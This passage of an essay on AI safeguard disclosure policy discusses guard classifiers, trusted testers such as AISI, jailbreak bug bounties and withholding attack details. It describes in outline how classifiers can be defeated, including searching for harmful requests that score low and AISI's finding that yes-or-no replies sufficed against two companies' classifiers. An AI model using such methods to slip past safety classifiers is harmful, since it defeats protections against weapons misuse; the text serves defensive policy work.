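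But Hall and colleagues see important differences between AI and ordinary security. A model's behavior depends on its training data, which a company may be unable to publish for legal or privacy reasons. Many AI systems also optimize a score that stands in for what the developer wants, and people who know how the score works can game it. Hall and colleagues find no good equivalent in ordinary security for a system that becomes less useful because its workings are public. A guard classifier has this problem because its score only approximates harmfulness, so an attacker who can calculate the score can search for harmful requests that score low.

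Companies may not be the best judges of how much secrecy is justified. Swire argued that companies with monopoly power are likely to hide more than is good for society, and that government agencies have strong incentives to do the same. Secrecy can protect a company from competitors and embarrassment as well as from attackers. An outside body that has seen the details can judge which of these a particular secret protects against, without publishing the details.

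### Testers with special access

Security researchers generally favor coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developer about a weakness privately and publish after a delay. A company can also disclose its defenses in stages, starting with a few trusted testers. It can tell more people later, but it can't recall model weights once strangers have downloaded them.

In Park and Park's model, examining a closed system costs everyone the same. Special access lowers that cost only for well-meaning testers. In the two-searcher example, suppose the company pays the well-meaning searcher to examine the closed system. The malicious searcher would get 3 by competing with him there and 10 by switching to the open system, so he switches. Real attackers may have reasons to stay, but the example shows that a company can attract helpful scrutiny without lowering the cost of examining the system for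 everyone.

AISI does this kind of testing for several companies. In his 2025 talk, Davies, a member of its testing team, described work with OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and with Anthropic on its Constitutional Classifiers. In both cases, the team found attacks, reported them, and helped the company fix them.

When AISI later ran an automated attack on both companies' classifiers, its most important privilege was that its accounts were exempt from bans. This let the team discover that yes-or-no replies alone were enough to defeat the classifiers. Ordinary researchers would probably have been banned before learning this, and the companies might have taken the lack of reports as a sign that their classifiers were strong.

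Testers who can see the classifier's scores, or run the classifier themselves, should find many weaknesses with fewer queries. The company then learns about problems that a patient attacker might eventually discover. It still needs some testers who see only what the public sees, because their results show how much harder its secrecy makes an attack.

The drawback of special access is that the company chooses who gets it. A small group may share habits and miss an unusual attack, and testers who depend on the company for access may hesitate to criticize it. Outsiders also have to trust the testers' verdict.

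### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, so more people can take part. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre think bounties could help companies discover how their safeguards can be bypassed, much as disclosure programs have helped with ordinary software.

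In Park and Park's terms, a bounty makes finding a weakness more valuable to a well-meaning searcher. In the two-searcher example, raising this value from 3 to more than 4 creates a second stable outcome, in which the well-meaning searcher examines the closed system. Money can also affect what people do with the weaknesses they find. Park and Park quote an anonymous hacker who now prefers to report weaknesses but says he would have sold them 10 or 15 years ago, when he needed money.

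However, the rules of a bounty can remove some of its benefits. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher needs the company's approval and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The company judges reports by criteria that the researcher can't see, and nobody may disclose a finding elsewhere without the company's consent.

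Companies have good reasons to require some confidentiality from researchers who find jailbreaks. A jailbreak that reveals how to make a weapon, for example, is dangerous to publish before the company has fixed it. But many researchers work partly for professional reputation, which they can't build on findings they may never discuss. A confidentiality agreement may also stop them from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. A company could reduce both problems by agreeing in advance to a date for publishing a summary, and by letting researchers report confidentially to other developers.

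AI Frontiers argues that people outside the programs have no safe way to report such a jailbreak directly to developers. Hall and colleagues add that the terms of service of many AI products forbid or discourage the research needed to find one. A malicious searcher can ignore those terms and open another account, while a university researcher may have to obey them, so the terms mainly deter the people a company wants to attract. A public reporting address and a promise not to punish good-faith research would deter fewer of them without revealing anything about the classifier.

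### Attack papers that withhold details

Like the companies, researchers who find an attack must decide what to disclose and to whom. After warning Anthropic and OpenAI, AISI published its general method and success rates, but withheld the attack texts, the code and some details of the algorithm to reduce the risk of misuse. The omissions help explain why even an expert with AISI's help took weeks to reproduce the attack.

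Withholding details is easier to justify for a method like this than for an ordinary software flaw. Coordinated disclosure usually assumes that the developer will have a fix by the end of the delay, so publishing the details then does less harm. If a company can't fully fix a weakness, there is no obvious date when the details become safe to publish. The most important findings were also useful without the details. Even a company that can't run the attack can learn from AISI's results that it should look for patterns across many queries.

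A company that wants to know whether its new monitoring works needs to run the attack, or something very like it. Anthropic and OpenAI could get help from AISI. Smaller developers and academic researchers may have to rebuild the method from an incomplete description, and if they get it wrong, they may conclude that a weak defense is strong. AISI or a similar body could give the code to defenders whose identity and purpose it has checked, or run the attack for them and report the results.

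The delay may also get shorter. Park and Park note that AI tools have made finding software vulnerabilities much faster and possible for more people. If such tools become equally good at filling the gaps in a published attack, work that takes an expert several weeks could take anyone with a good model a few hours.
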